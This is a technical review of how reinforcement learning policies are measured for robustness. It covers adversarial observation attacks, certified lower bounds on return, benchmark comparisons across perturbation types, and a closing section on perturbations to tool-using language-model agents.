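A policy's worst-case return is the lowest return that sensor errors of a given size could cause. Tests with random noise don't measure it, because they draw errors by chance instead of choosing the most damaging ones. Researchers can rarely compute the worst-case return exactly for a neural network, so they try to compute upper and lower bounds on it.

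### A bound from each side

An attack is a search for a perturbation that lowers the return. Whatever it finds belongs to the perturbation set, so the worst-case return cannot be higher than the return under the attack. A certificate is a proof that the return stays above some level under every perturbation in the set, so the worst-case return cannot be lower than that level:

$$\text{certified return} \;\le\; \min_{u \in U} J(\pi, u) \;\le\; \text{return under the best attack found}.$$

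Suppose a policy has a nominal return of 200, the strongest known attack reduces it to 120, and a certificate guarantees at least 40. The worst-case return then lies between 40 and 120. This range may narrow from above with a stronger attack or from below with a better proof.

A failed attack leaves the upper bound unchanged and is weak evidence that a policy is robust, because another attack might succeed. A low certificate is equally weak evidence that the policy is fragile, since the proven bound may be loose. The two bounds are comparable only if they refer to the same policy and the same perturbation set, which is not always true of the numbers that papers compare. Both usually come from a limited number of episodes, so each also has some sampling error.

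### An adversary between the sensors and the policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its usual form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one thing to an ordinary decision process: an adversary that replaces the true state $s$ with a false reading $\hat{s}$ from a small set $B(s)$ around it. The policy acts on the false reading, while the environment moves on from the true state. In most experiments $B(s)$ contains every reading that differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ in each sensor. Under the worst adversary, the value of a policy satisfies

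$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a) + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

As with the adversaries that push a robot, finding the best one for a frozen policy is a reinforcement learning problem with the agent's reward reversed. The "action" is now the false reading that the adversary passes on, and the next state follows the rule

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

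which merges the policy and the environment into a single environment. Any standard algorithm can therefore train the adversary, and a perfect adversary would give the exact worst-case return. (If the policy has a memory, the adversary's state has to include the contents of that memory.)

This resembles partial observability, except that the worst rule $p(o \mid s)$ depends on the policy. In a partially observable task the rule is fixed, and a good policy can exploit it. In the mirrored camera example, an agent starts on the left or the right and earns 1 for heading to the opposite side. If the camera always mirrors the scene, the agent can learn to reverse what it sees and earn 1 every time. An adversary that may show either side would show this agent the true side, and the agent would earn nothing.

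Suppose the policy heads right with probability $x$ when the camera shows "left" and with probability $y$ when it shows "right". An agent that starts on the left needs to head right, so the adversary shows whichever side makes that less likely, and the agent earns $\min(x, y)$. An agent that starts on the right needs to head left, and earns $1 - \max(x, y)$. A policy that always heads right earns 1 from the left and 0 from the right, while a coin toss earns one half from each. No policy is best from both sides, and no deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss from both. Zhang and colleagues prove that state-adversarial processes can have both properties. An ordinary Markov decision process has neither, because some deterministic policy is always best from every state.

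*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a second paper from the same group, demonstrated the problem on a small grid with a goal and several traps. The agent chose its actions from a table, without a neural network, and reached the goal easily when its observations were accurate. An adversary that could report a neighbouring cell instead of the real one repeatedly led it into a trap, so a policy can be fragile even without a neural network. Holding that adversary fixed reduces the task to a partially observable one. A policy with eight memory states, computed for that adversary alone, then earned close to the full reward.

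### How stronger attacks lowered the scores

The earliest attacks used in these measurements take a single gradient step. They compute which direction of change in each reading would make the agent's preferred action less likely, and move every reading by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Later versions take several smaller steps. Both treat each moment separately, so they may miss a small error that leads to a fall later.

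The 2020 paper added two attacks. One searches for the reading that changes the policy's action the most. The other learns a new estimate of the frozen policy's returns, then searches for the reading that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated return. In 2021 the same group trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, as the theory suggests. Earlier attacks had made a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) stop moving, but this one made it walk backwards and collect negative rewards. The group calls the adversary "optimal" in quotation marks because it is a network that training only brings near the optimum.

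In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) split the adversary into two parts. A learned part sets the direction in which to shift the agent's choice of action, and a separate calculation finds the permitted reading that shifts it furthest in that direction. They prove that the best adversary of this form is as strong as any other. This adversary is also easier to train when an agent has many sensors and few actions. However, it needs access to the policy's network, whereas the other 2021 adversary only needs to run the policy.

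Sun and colleagues ran these attacks on Ant, which has 111 readings, with errors of up to 0.15 in each normalised reading. Three of the four policies had special training. SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO whenever nearby readings lead to different actions. ATLA trains the agent and a learned adversary in turns, here with a memory and the SA-PPO penalty as well. PA-ATLA does the same with the newer adversary. Each number is a mean over 50 episodes:

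| Attack | Plain PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,359 | 5,469 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 | 5,366 | 5,496 |
| Largest change of action (2020) | 1,759 | 4,662 | 5,240 | 5,328 |
| New estimate of returns (2020) | 268 | 3,412 | 4,136 | 4,124 |
| Learned adversary (2021) | −872 | 2,511 | 3,765 | 3,694 |
| Two-part adversary (2021) | −2,580 | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 |

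The policies are the same in every row. Under the attacks of 2020, SA-PPO keeps 79 per cent of its nominal return. The learned adversary cuts that to 59 per cent, and under the two-part adversary the robot earns less than it would by standing still. Each of the earlier figures was a correct upper bound on the worst-case return but a poor estimate of it.

PA-ATLA has by far the highest return in the last row, at 2,986, but it trained against that kind of adversary. ATLA also did well against the kind it trained on, with a return of 3,765, but the next kind cut that to 220. PA-ATLA's return may also fall under a new attack.

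The collapse is less severe on other robots. SA-PPO on the half-cheetah still earned 2,512 under the two-part adversary, down from its nominal 3,632. The newest attack isn't always the strongest. PA-ATLA on the hopper earned 2,521 against the two-part adversary but only 1,529 against the older learned one. A sensible evaluation therefore runs many attacks and reports the lowest return. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of adversaries against each agent and kept the worst result. They also trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness, which guards against lucky training runs.

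Sun and colleagues also rank the defences by their average return across the five perturbed tests. ATLA averages 3,745 on Ant, although its return under one attack is 220. Adding another weak attack would raise the average without making the policy any safer.

An attack that is optimal in theory can also do little damage in practice. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a DQN agent scored 20 against the 2021 learned adversary, −10 against a single-step gradient attack and −21 against the two-part adversary, all with the same small limit on the change to each pixel. Testing with only the learned adversary could have made the agent look robust, but that adversary had to produce a perturbation for the whole image at every step and did not learn to do so in the training time it had.

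### Defences that did more harm than the attacks

Some defences leave the policy alone and process its readings before it acts on them. Mohan and colleagues used their library RoAd-RL to test such defences on DQN, PPO and SAC agents in two tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. With six agents, four attack settings (one of them no attack) and eight defence settings (one of them no defence), that makes 192 combinations, each with 600 episodes. They scored each by the area under the return curve for errors up to 0.05, divided by the same agent's area without attack or defence, so that 1 means no loss. A selection of the results:

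| Agent and attack | No defence | Average of last 3 readings | Rounding to 4 bits | Clipping outliers | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN lander, one gradient step | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| SAC lander, ten gradient steps | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| SAC driver, one gradient step | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.987 | 0.318 | 0.153 |

The detector replaces any reading it flags as suspicious with the last one it accepted. With the detector, the DQN lander scored between −2.02 and −2.03 under all three attacks, so the attack hardly mattered and the detector itself lowered the score. A landing craft's readings change quickly, and the detector probably flagged ordinary motion as tampering and left the agent with stale data.

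Mohan and colleagues write that averaging the readings consistently performs well. It usually does on the lander. The attacks did not lower the SAC driver's score, but averaging cut it by almost half. A defence therefore also needs a test without any attack, to show whether the attack or the defence caused the loss.

Some of the high scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defence in the published results, which suggests that its policy acts much the same regardless of its observations. The DQN lander scored higher under the ten-step attack (0.848) than under the single-step one (0.793), so at least the ten-step attack fell well short of the worst case. All three attacks compute their errors from the policy's network alone, before the defence acts, and none plans ahead. An adversary trained against the policy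 and its defence together could well lower the defended scores.

### Certifying a single step

A certificate has to cover every permitted reading, including those nobody has tried. One approach is to calculate the range of outputs the network can produce from all permitted readings. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing this range exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Practical methods compute a wider range that is certain to contain the exact one.

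The same researchers had introduced such a method, CARRL, a year earlier. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with a trained DQN and a margin $\varepsilon$ for each sensor, so that a margin in metres needn't equal one in radians. Each input to the network becomes a range, from the reading minus $\varepsilon$ to the reading plus $\varepsilon$. Most units in the network output their input $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input range is all positive or all negative, its output is easy to follow. If the range runs from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, CARRL encloses the output between two parallel lines:

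$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

A small example shows how the lines tighten a bound. Suppose a network takes one reading $x$, known to lie between −1 and 1, and outputs $\max(0, x+1) - \max(0, x)$. The lowest possible output is 0. Using only the ranges, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the lower bound is −1. The first term always equals $x + 1$, and the line above the second term is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)$, so the output is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)$, which is never below 0. The bound is exact here but not in general, because the two lines lie $-ul/(u-l)$ apart and each unit whose input range straddles zero can add slack. This slack widens the ranges in the next layer, so more units there straddle zero, and the bounds tend to loosen as networks get deeper.

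The calculation gives a proven lower bound on the network's value estimate for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. If swerving has an estimate of 10 and a lower bound of 2, and braking has an estimate of 8 and a lower bound of 6, the agent brakes. Everett and colleagues explain that an agent needs such a rule because it has to act at every step and some wrong actions are far worse than others, whereas an image classifier can flag a doubtful image and stop there.

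CARRL certifies an action's estimated value at a single step, not the return of an episode, and the error budget resets at every step. It also assumes that the DQN learned its values perfectly, so the bound applies to the network's estimate and not to the reward the agent will collect.

CARRL's best-known result is a measurement, not a certificate. On a cart-pole task capped at 200 steps, a small DQN scored 199 on clean readings and 141 when uniform noise of up to 0.25 disturbed every reading. CARRL with a margin of 0.05 raised the noisy score to 180. That margin is a fifth of the noise range, so the errors in all four readings fell within it on only about one step in 600. On the other steps, the true state lay outside the range the bounds covered and the guarantee did not apply, so CARRL helped mainly as a cautious rule of thumb.

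A larger margin is the obvious remedy, but it can make the agent too cautious. In a simulation where a robot had to pass a pedestrian, margins above about 0.1 made the robot run away from the pedestrian and never reach its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that the wider ranges included states far from the training data, where the DQN's estimates were poor.

### From single steps to the return

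Zhang and colleagues (2020) use similar bounds to certify that the agent's action stays the same under any permitted error. If that holds at every step of an episode, the episode runs exactly as it would have without the adversary, so its return is unchanged. They trained DQN agents to keep these bounds narrow and allowed errors of up to one grey level (1/255) in every pixel. They could certify every action in the test episodes on Pong, 99.7 per cent on BankHeist and 96.9 per cent on RoadRunner.

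Even with shares that high, a single uncertified step can send the agent to a different state, and no certificate then covers the rest of the episode. If uncertified steps occurred independently, an agent with 99.7 per cent of its actions certified would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncertified one. At 96.9 per cent, the chance would fall to 4 per cent after just 100 steps.

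Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss of return when actions do change. Let $D$ be the largest total-variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false reading. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the loss is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R\, D.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about $19{,}800\,RD$, but the agent can't lose more than $100R$. The bound is therefore vacuous unless false readings change the action probabilities by less than about half a per cent in every state. A DQN chooses its action deterministically, so $D$ is 1 if a false reading changes its choice in any state.

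Training for certificates can lower an agent's score. On RoadRunner the certifiable agent scored 15,172 on clean images, while a plain DQN scored 36,946. A third agent, trained against gradient attacks but not for certificates, scored 34,032 on clean images and 20,402 under a ten-step attack, more than the certifiable agent scored in either condition. However, none of its actions could be certified. On Pong, an agent trained the same way scored a perfect 21 under attack, but again none of its actions could be certified, so its worst-case score could be anything from −21 to 21.

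### Certifying a whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly and let individual actions change. Their agent adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its own readings at every step. The adversary has one budget $B$ for the whole episode, which it may spread out or save for the moments that matter:

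$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert^2} \le B,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the error it adds at step $t$. If the noisy agent reaches a given return with probability $p$ when there is no adversary, it still does so under any permitted adversary with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The formula works because a shift much smaller than $\sigma$ produces readings that the agent's own noise could easily have produced. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time without an attack is guaranteed to succeed at least 74 per cent of the time if $B = \sigma$, 36 per cent if $B = 2\sigma$ and 9 per cent if $B = 3\sigma$. The proof is hardest for adversaries that watch the game and adapt. Kumar and colleagues show that adapting cannot lower the guarantee further than using the whole budget on one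 reading at the first step. For tasks with many possible returns, they apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each level and add the results to bound the expected return. They estimate these probabilities from 10,000 episodes, so the certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence.

The certificate belongs to the noisy agent, not to the policy without the added noise. It doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the proof uses only how often the agent succeeds. It does depend on the length of the episode. An adversary that adds an error of size 0.05 at every one of $T$ steps uses a budget of $0.05\sqrt{T}$. For an agent with $\sigma = 0.5$ that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at every length, the guarantees would be:

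| Steps | Budget | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 500 | 1.12 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 2.24 | 2% |

The agent could keep the guarantee constant in longer episodes by adding more noise to its observations, but at some point the noise would obscure them.

Kumar and colleagues ran into this limit on Pong. They obtained useful certificates for a version that ends after the first goal, which typically takes about 100 steps, but not for the full game, which ends when one side has 21 goals. The proof has to cover environments in which one early error ruins all later rewards. In Pong, each round starts almost afresh, so an error in one round does little harm in the next, but the certificate does not take this into account.

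The number of readings also matters. Changing all 7,056 pixels of an $84 \times 84$ image by one grey level for 100 steps takes a budget of about 3.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Even if the smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the whole scale, and the agent still won 99 per cent of its rounds, the guaranteed win rate would be only 17 per cent. Certifying each action is therefore better suited to small errors in every reading, and smoothing to a limited total error that an adversary may concentrate on a few moments.

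On the cart-pole and on one-round Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed returns were higher than the undefended agents' measured returns under attack, which is an argument for choosing the smoothed agents. The smoothed agents' own returns under attack stayed far above the certificate, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was too low or their attacks too weak. They constructed an environment and a policy for which the certificate's formula is exact, so any better certificate would have to use some knowledge of the task.

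Other papers have tried to narrow the gap. *CROP* (2021) offers two kinds of certificate for an episode. One adds noise to the entire trajectory and bounds the mean or a chosen percentile of the return. The other smooths each state separately and searches through all the action changes an adversary could cause, which gives an absolute lower bound on the return. That search can become very large. With two possible actions at each of 20 uncertain steps, there are more than a million sequences to check. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean return by optimising over the probability distributions of observations that an adversary could produce. *CAMP in the Odyssey* instead changes the training so that the certificate covers larger errors.

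Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, also changed the training. They replaced the mean return $\mathbb{E}[X]$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta X}\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[X],$$

where a negative $\beta$ penalises returns that vary a lot. Moderately cautious training generally raised the certified return, especially for large error budgets. With still more caution it fell again, because the policies gave up too much reward to begin with.

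### Are worst-case errors realistic?

A common objection is that real sensor errors aren't chosen to exploit the policy or do the most harm at every step. The gap between random and chosen errors is large. On Ant, plain PPO scored 5,261 under random noise and −2,580 under the strongest attack, with the same limit on the error in each reading.

Adversarial noise does more harm than random noise largely because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose an agent's action depends on the sum of $d$ readings, each of which may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. An adversary can give all the errors the same sign and shift the sum by $d\varepsilon$. If the errors are independent and uniform, the sum has a standard deviation of only $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The adversary's shift is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3d}$, which is about 3.5 for the cart-pole's four readings, 18 for Ant's 111 and 145 for an $84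 \times 84$ image. Random noise will therefore almost never come close to the worst case for an agent that works from images.

Some published perturbations also couldn't occur in a real camera. The limit in the Pong test by Sun and colleagues was 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level, so rounding the image to whole grey levels would erase the attack. Designing for the worst case can hurt performance too, as it did for the robot that ran away from the pedestrian. In the same simulation, CARRL's best margin grew in step with the size of the attack, but Lütjens and colleagues found no such relation for random noise. They suggest this is because an adversary picks errors at the edge of the permitted range, while noise mostly falls inside it.

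The objection is correct that return under attack doesn't predict ordinary performance, but random noise isn't necessarily the realistic alternative. Errors can also point the same way for many steps, like the camera offset in the robot-hand tests, and do far more harm than independent noise. Nobody knows in advance which pattern of errors a particular sensor will produce, but a certificate covers every pattern within its limit and requires no probabilities. If someone tampers with the readings on purpose, the adversary is the realistic model. The failures also don't all depend on impossibly small changes. With changes limited to one whole grey level, a plain DQN's return on Pong fell from 20.7 to −21 in the 2020 tests.

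The perturbation set is a better target for criticism. The usual set lets the error in each of 111 readings jump from one extreme to the other between consecutive steps, which few faulty sensors would do. If the likely fault is a constant offset, an experimenter can search for the worst constant offset instead. On the cart-pole, this means searching over four numbers, without training an adversary. The agent's return under that offset would be at least as high as its return under the worst adversary with the same limit.

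## Whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to others

A policy can be robust to one perturbation but not to another, so an engineer who ranks policies under a few convenient perturbations can't trust that ranking under all the others. Papers often call a policy "robust" without saying which perturbations it is robust to.

To test the claim, give each policy $\pi$ one number $r_\pi$ for its robustness and each perturbation $u$ one number $d_u$ for its difficulty. Suppose these two numbers determine the share of nominal return that the policy retains:

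$$\rho(\pi, u) = g(r_\pi, d_u),$$

where $g$ rises with robustness and falls with difficulty. A policy may then lose 5 per cent under one perturbation and 80 per cent under another, simply because the other is more difficult. But two policies can never swap places. If one retains more than the other under some perturbation, it retains at least as much under all of them. So only reversals between policies count against the claim, however much the losses differ from one perturbation to the next.

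Reversals are easy to produce on paper. Take again a system whose distance $x$ from its target grows by 5 per cent a step, and a policy that removes a fixed share of the distance it reads. A gentle policy removes a tenth and a forceful one removes half:

| Test | Gentle policy | Forceful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Steady push that adds 1 to $x$ at every step | Lasting shift of 20 | Lasting shift of 2.2 |
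| Independent reading errors, standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.32 | Standard deviation 0.60 |
| Longest delay in the readings before it becomes unstable | 11 steps | 2 steps |

The forceful policy cancels a push quickly, but it turns every reading error into a large movement and overshoots when its readings are old. No single number can rank these two policies. Experiments still need to measure how often the ranking of trained networks reverses like this between perturbations, and how much robustness carries over anyway.

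### The widest comparison

*RobustRLlib*, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, covers 23 algorithms, of which six are standard, 15 are designed for robustness, and two are designed for robustness while limiting a safety cost. For most tasks, the researchers trained each algorithm from five random seeds, froze the policies, and ran each for 20 episodes per condition. Every policy was tested on the same episode seeds, so the comparisons are paired.

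Of the 273 perturbation settings, 220 change one factor at a time, on tasks that range from hopping to driving. Twenty of the algorithms were tested on these settings. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the robust methods scored an average of 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest of four perturbation levels. At the most severe level, both groups scored much lower, and the robust methods' advantage fell to 5.1 points.

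All 220 settings alter the physics or the way the motors respond, so the shrinking advantage applies to larger changes in dynamics, not to other kinds of perturbation. The training range may explain part of the shrinkage. On the three walking and running robots, SAC with domain randomisation trained on gravity, body shape and motor strength within 10 per cent of normal. The mildest test level is exactly 10 per cent from normal and the most severe is 40 per cent.

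The advantage also depends on the baseline. Three methods that learn a generative model of the dynamics beat the pool of standard algorithms by 9.8 points, but they beat IQL, the standard algorithm they are built on, by only 2.5, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. The methods that learn by interacting with a simulator gained more over their own base algorithms, about 5.5 to 6.6 points. That group includes ATLA, which trained for about 5 million steps while plain PPO trained for 2 million, so some of ATLA's gain could come from longer training. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it.

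Another 44 settings do compare different kinds of perturbation. Among the methods that learn by interaction, SAC with domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics and delays, while ATLA with the SA-PPO penalty did best under disturbed readings and motors. Among the methods that learn from recorded data, the best performers varied with the kind of perturbation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the perturbation a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it does best.

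The two leaders just named each came first on the kind of perturbation they were designed for and also on one they were not. ATLA trained only against false readings, so its lead under motor disturbances suggests that some robustness carries over. But the leader changes with the kind of perturbation, which would not happen if a single number captured robustness. The evidence is narrow on both points, because all 44 settings use the one-legged hopper, with about five settings for each kind of perturbation.

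In tests on a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest return over five altered conditions stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. Policies that succeed equally often can also differ in safety. In a drawer-opening task, two methods reached 99.6 per cent success under altered physics, but one kept its joints within the safety budget in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none.

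The largest contrast in the benchmark comes from the robot policy that works from camera images, which is built on a vision-language model. It kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest change of gravity, but 0.33 under the heaviest blur. This is only one policy, however, and it could lose more performance to blur than to gravity even if a single number described each policy's robustness. The score also measures how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, not whether they complete the task of inserting a battery into a computer mouse.

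The most damaging perturbation also varies from task to task. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO on simulated robot hands that play the piano. Disturbed actions and altered starting positions of the hands did the most damage, while changes in gravity and friction generally did less. But for the hopper, changed dynamics did the most damage.

### Perturbations in combination

Real robots usually face several changes at once, so Chen and colleagues tested their strongest method of each type under combined perturbations. The methods were RORL, which learns from recorded data, and ATLA with the SA-PPO penalty. For the hopper, they altered friction, masses and motor strength, applied occasional pushes of 119 newtons, and added motor noise and a delay of one or two steps. For an arm that pushes an object, they altered the physics, added sensor noise, made the control rate irregular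 and moved the goal 25 centimetres from its usual place. Both methods fell below half of their nominal scores, and each combination lowered scores more than any of its parts did alone.

That does not yet show that the perturbations make each other worse. If they did their damage independently, the retained shares would multiply:

$$\rho(\pi, u_1 \text{ and } u_2) = \rho(\pi, u_1)\,\rho(\pi, u_2).$$

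If their effects multiply, two perturbations that each lower the score by 30 per cent would together leave 49 per cent of it, which is less than half. On the hopper, the delay alone lowered the score by about two thirds and the changed dynamics alone lowered it by even more, so either one reduced it to below half. A combined score well below the product of the fractions left by each perturbation would be evidence that the perturbations interact, and one above it would suggest that their effects partly overlap.

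The pushing test was also extreme, with the masses of the arm's links ranging from 0.03 to 32 times normal and the damping in its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times. Failure under those conditions is weak evidence that an agent would fail on a robot that is slightly too heavy and has a slightly noisy sensor. Even so, an agent that passes each test separately may still fail when they are combined.

### Older results, sorted by what changed

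Wibowo and colleagues went back to two published benchmarks and sorted their results by which part of the agent's interaction with its environment had changed. One was Robust-Gymnasium (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment itself. These are its results for PPO on the half-cheetah, where the return without any noise was 5,751:

| Where the noise was | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
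|---|---|---|
| Observations, in the test | 901 (84% lost) | 616 (89% lost) |
| Actions, in the test | 3,790 (34% lost) | 3,072 (47% lost) |
| Rewards, in training only | 6,812 (18% gained) | 6,351 (10% gained) |

The agent looks much more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations, but Wibowo and colleagues warn that noise with the same standard deviation is not necessarily equally severe in both. Reward noise can only matter in training, because a frozen policy does not use the reward. The last row, unlike the others, therefore compares newly trained policies with the original one. The gain there may be due to chance, since there is no measure of the spread between training runs.

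The other benchmark, RL-ViGen (Yuan and colleagues, 2023), is more informative because it tests several methods under the same changes. It trains agents to control a simulated robot hand from camera images and then changes what the camera shows. These are the success rates of three methods, in per cent, under the harder version of each change:

| Method | Original scene | New colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera |
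|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 22 |

SGQN and PIE-G perform almost equally well in the original scene. PIE-G scores nearly twice as high as SGQN when the colours change, but SGQN scores three times as high as PIE-G when the camera moves. A difference in difficulty between the two changes can't explain this reversal, because a harder change should lower both methods' scores without swapping their order. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the original-scene scores from published learning curves, but the reversal appears in the reported test scores and doesn't depend on those estimates.

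Robustness can also fail to carry over between changes in the same category. In a driving simulator, the SVEA method had a return of about 90 in training, 98 under mild changes in weather and light, and 3.3 on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues classify both the weather and road changes as changes to the initial state. Their classification is useful for stating what changed, but a policy that passes one test in a category may still fail another.

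### When the agent keeps learning

Wibowo and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own that let them alter each of the five parts separately. An agent on a 30 by 30 grid had to reach a target while avoiding ten obstacles, and saw only the cells around it. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C five times each, made one change after 250 episodes, and let the agents keep learning for another 150. They changed the side from which the agents started, shifted the agents' view by one cell, made the obstacles move, changed the rewards, or rounded the numbers from which the agents chose their actions.

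To score the response, they put performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and computed a shift adaptation score:

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{rec}})(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

Here $Z_{\text{end}}$ is performance at the end, $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery time, $H_{\text{post}}$ is the time observed after the change and $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the rise from the lowest point to the end. $Z_{\text{final}}$ is the average performance after the change, moved part of the way towards the average before it. The mean scores were:

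| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Agent's view | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Rounding in the software | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Movement of the obstacles | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Rewards | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN was much more robust to moving obstacles than to a shifted view, and the reverse was true of PPO. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge that several of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

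These results are about adaptation, so they do not settle whether the robustness of a fixed policy carries over. The score is also higher for agents that performed well before the change. If two agents both stay at 0.5 after the change, one that fell from 0.9 scores 0.38 and one that fell from 0.6 scores 0.34, although the first lost four times as much.

Wibowo and colleagues also measure the immediate effect of the change, before any further learning, which is closer to robustness. But they compute success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after the change can move it by at most 0.02. All the reported values lie between −0.020 and 0.004. Running each frozen policy for a few hundred episodes just after the change would have given a usable measure.

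### Attacks and everyday image changes

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) gives a notation for tests of whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to another. The subscript is what was altered in training and the superscript is what is altered in testing, so $\mathcal{G}_S^{\pi}$ means training with altered states and testing with an altered policy.

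Adversarial training may not make agents more robust to ordinary image changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reported that, in Atari games, agents with ordinary training held up better than adversarially trained ones when the screen images changed in natural ways, for example in brightness.

The size of the changes may be part of the reason. Adversarial training often guards against changes of about one grey level per pixel, while a visible change in brightness shifts most pixels by many levels. This difference would explain why adversarial training failed to help, but not why ordinary training did better.

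A 2026 test on the hopper offers a partial comparison. ATLA performed best when the readings were disturbed, in a test that mixed random noise with deliberate attacks, so adversarial training does not always make a policy worse at handling ordinary noise. However, the hopper has 11 readings and no camera, so this result does not test the finding about images.

### Language-model agents that use tools

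The same question now arises for language models that call software tools, such as a search function or a calendar. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 tasks that each require a correct tool call and applied 22 types of perturbation, which gave 3,522 altered tasks. They sorted the types by parts of the decision process and tested 21 models:

| Part | Example of a perturbation | Typical loss of accuracy |
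|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | Misleading information about a tool's cost | About 40 points |
| Transition | An error message in reply to the first call | About 30 points |

The "reward" perturbations change the names and descriptions of tools, which the model reads as text, so they count as observation changes under the definitions used for robots. The gap between 5 and 40 points is therefore largely a difference between two kinds of observation change, and it shows that misleading text does far more harm than misspelt text.

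Which of two models in the same family, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, is more robust depends on the perturbation. Without perturbation, they are about equally accurate, at 74.9 and 75.4 per cent. Misleading tool information lowers accuracy by 46.4 points for the smaller model and 36.6 for the larger, while error messages lower it by 25.0 and 37.7 points respectively. Each loss is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the difference between the models is fairly clear for error messages and borderline for misleading information.

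Zhou and colleagues also tested carry-over directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on tasks with altered observations, actions and reward information, but never with error messages. They compared it with the same model trained by the same method on clean tasks. The two were about equally accurate on clean tasks. With error messages, the model trained on clean tasks lost 31.5 points, while the one trained on perturbed tasks lost 23.1, about 27 per cent less.

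The reason seems to be that the model more often makes another call after an error message. Failures in which it made no further call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose slightly. Before either kind of training, though, the model lost only 23.7 points to error messages and still answered 37 per cent of these tasks correctly. Clean training lowered that to 32 per cent, and perturbed training raised it to 41. About half of the apparent carry-over therefore makes up for harm done by clean training.

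A second test left the reward perturbations out of training. Training on altered observations and actions alone raised accuracy under misleading tool information from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent. When a training set of the same size also included misleading information, accuracy reached 30.3 per cent. Training on the other perturbations alone gave a little over a third of that improvement.

### One property or many

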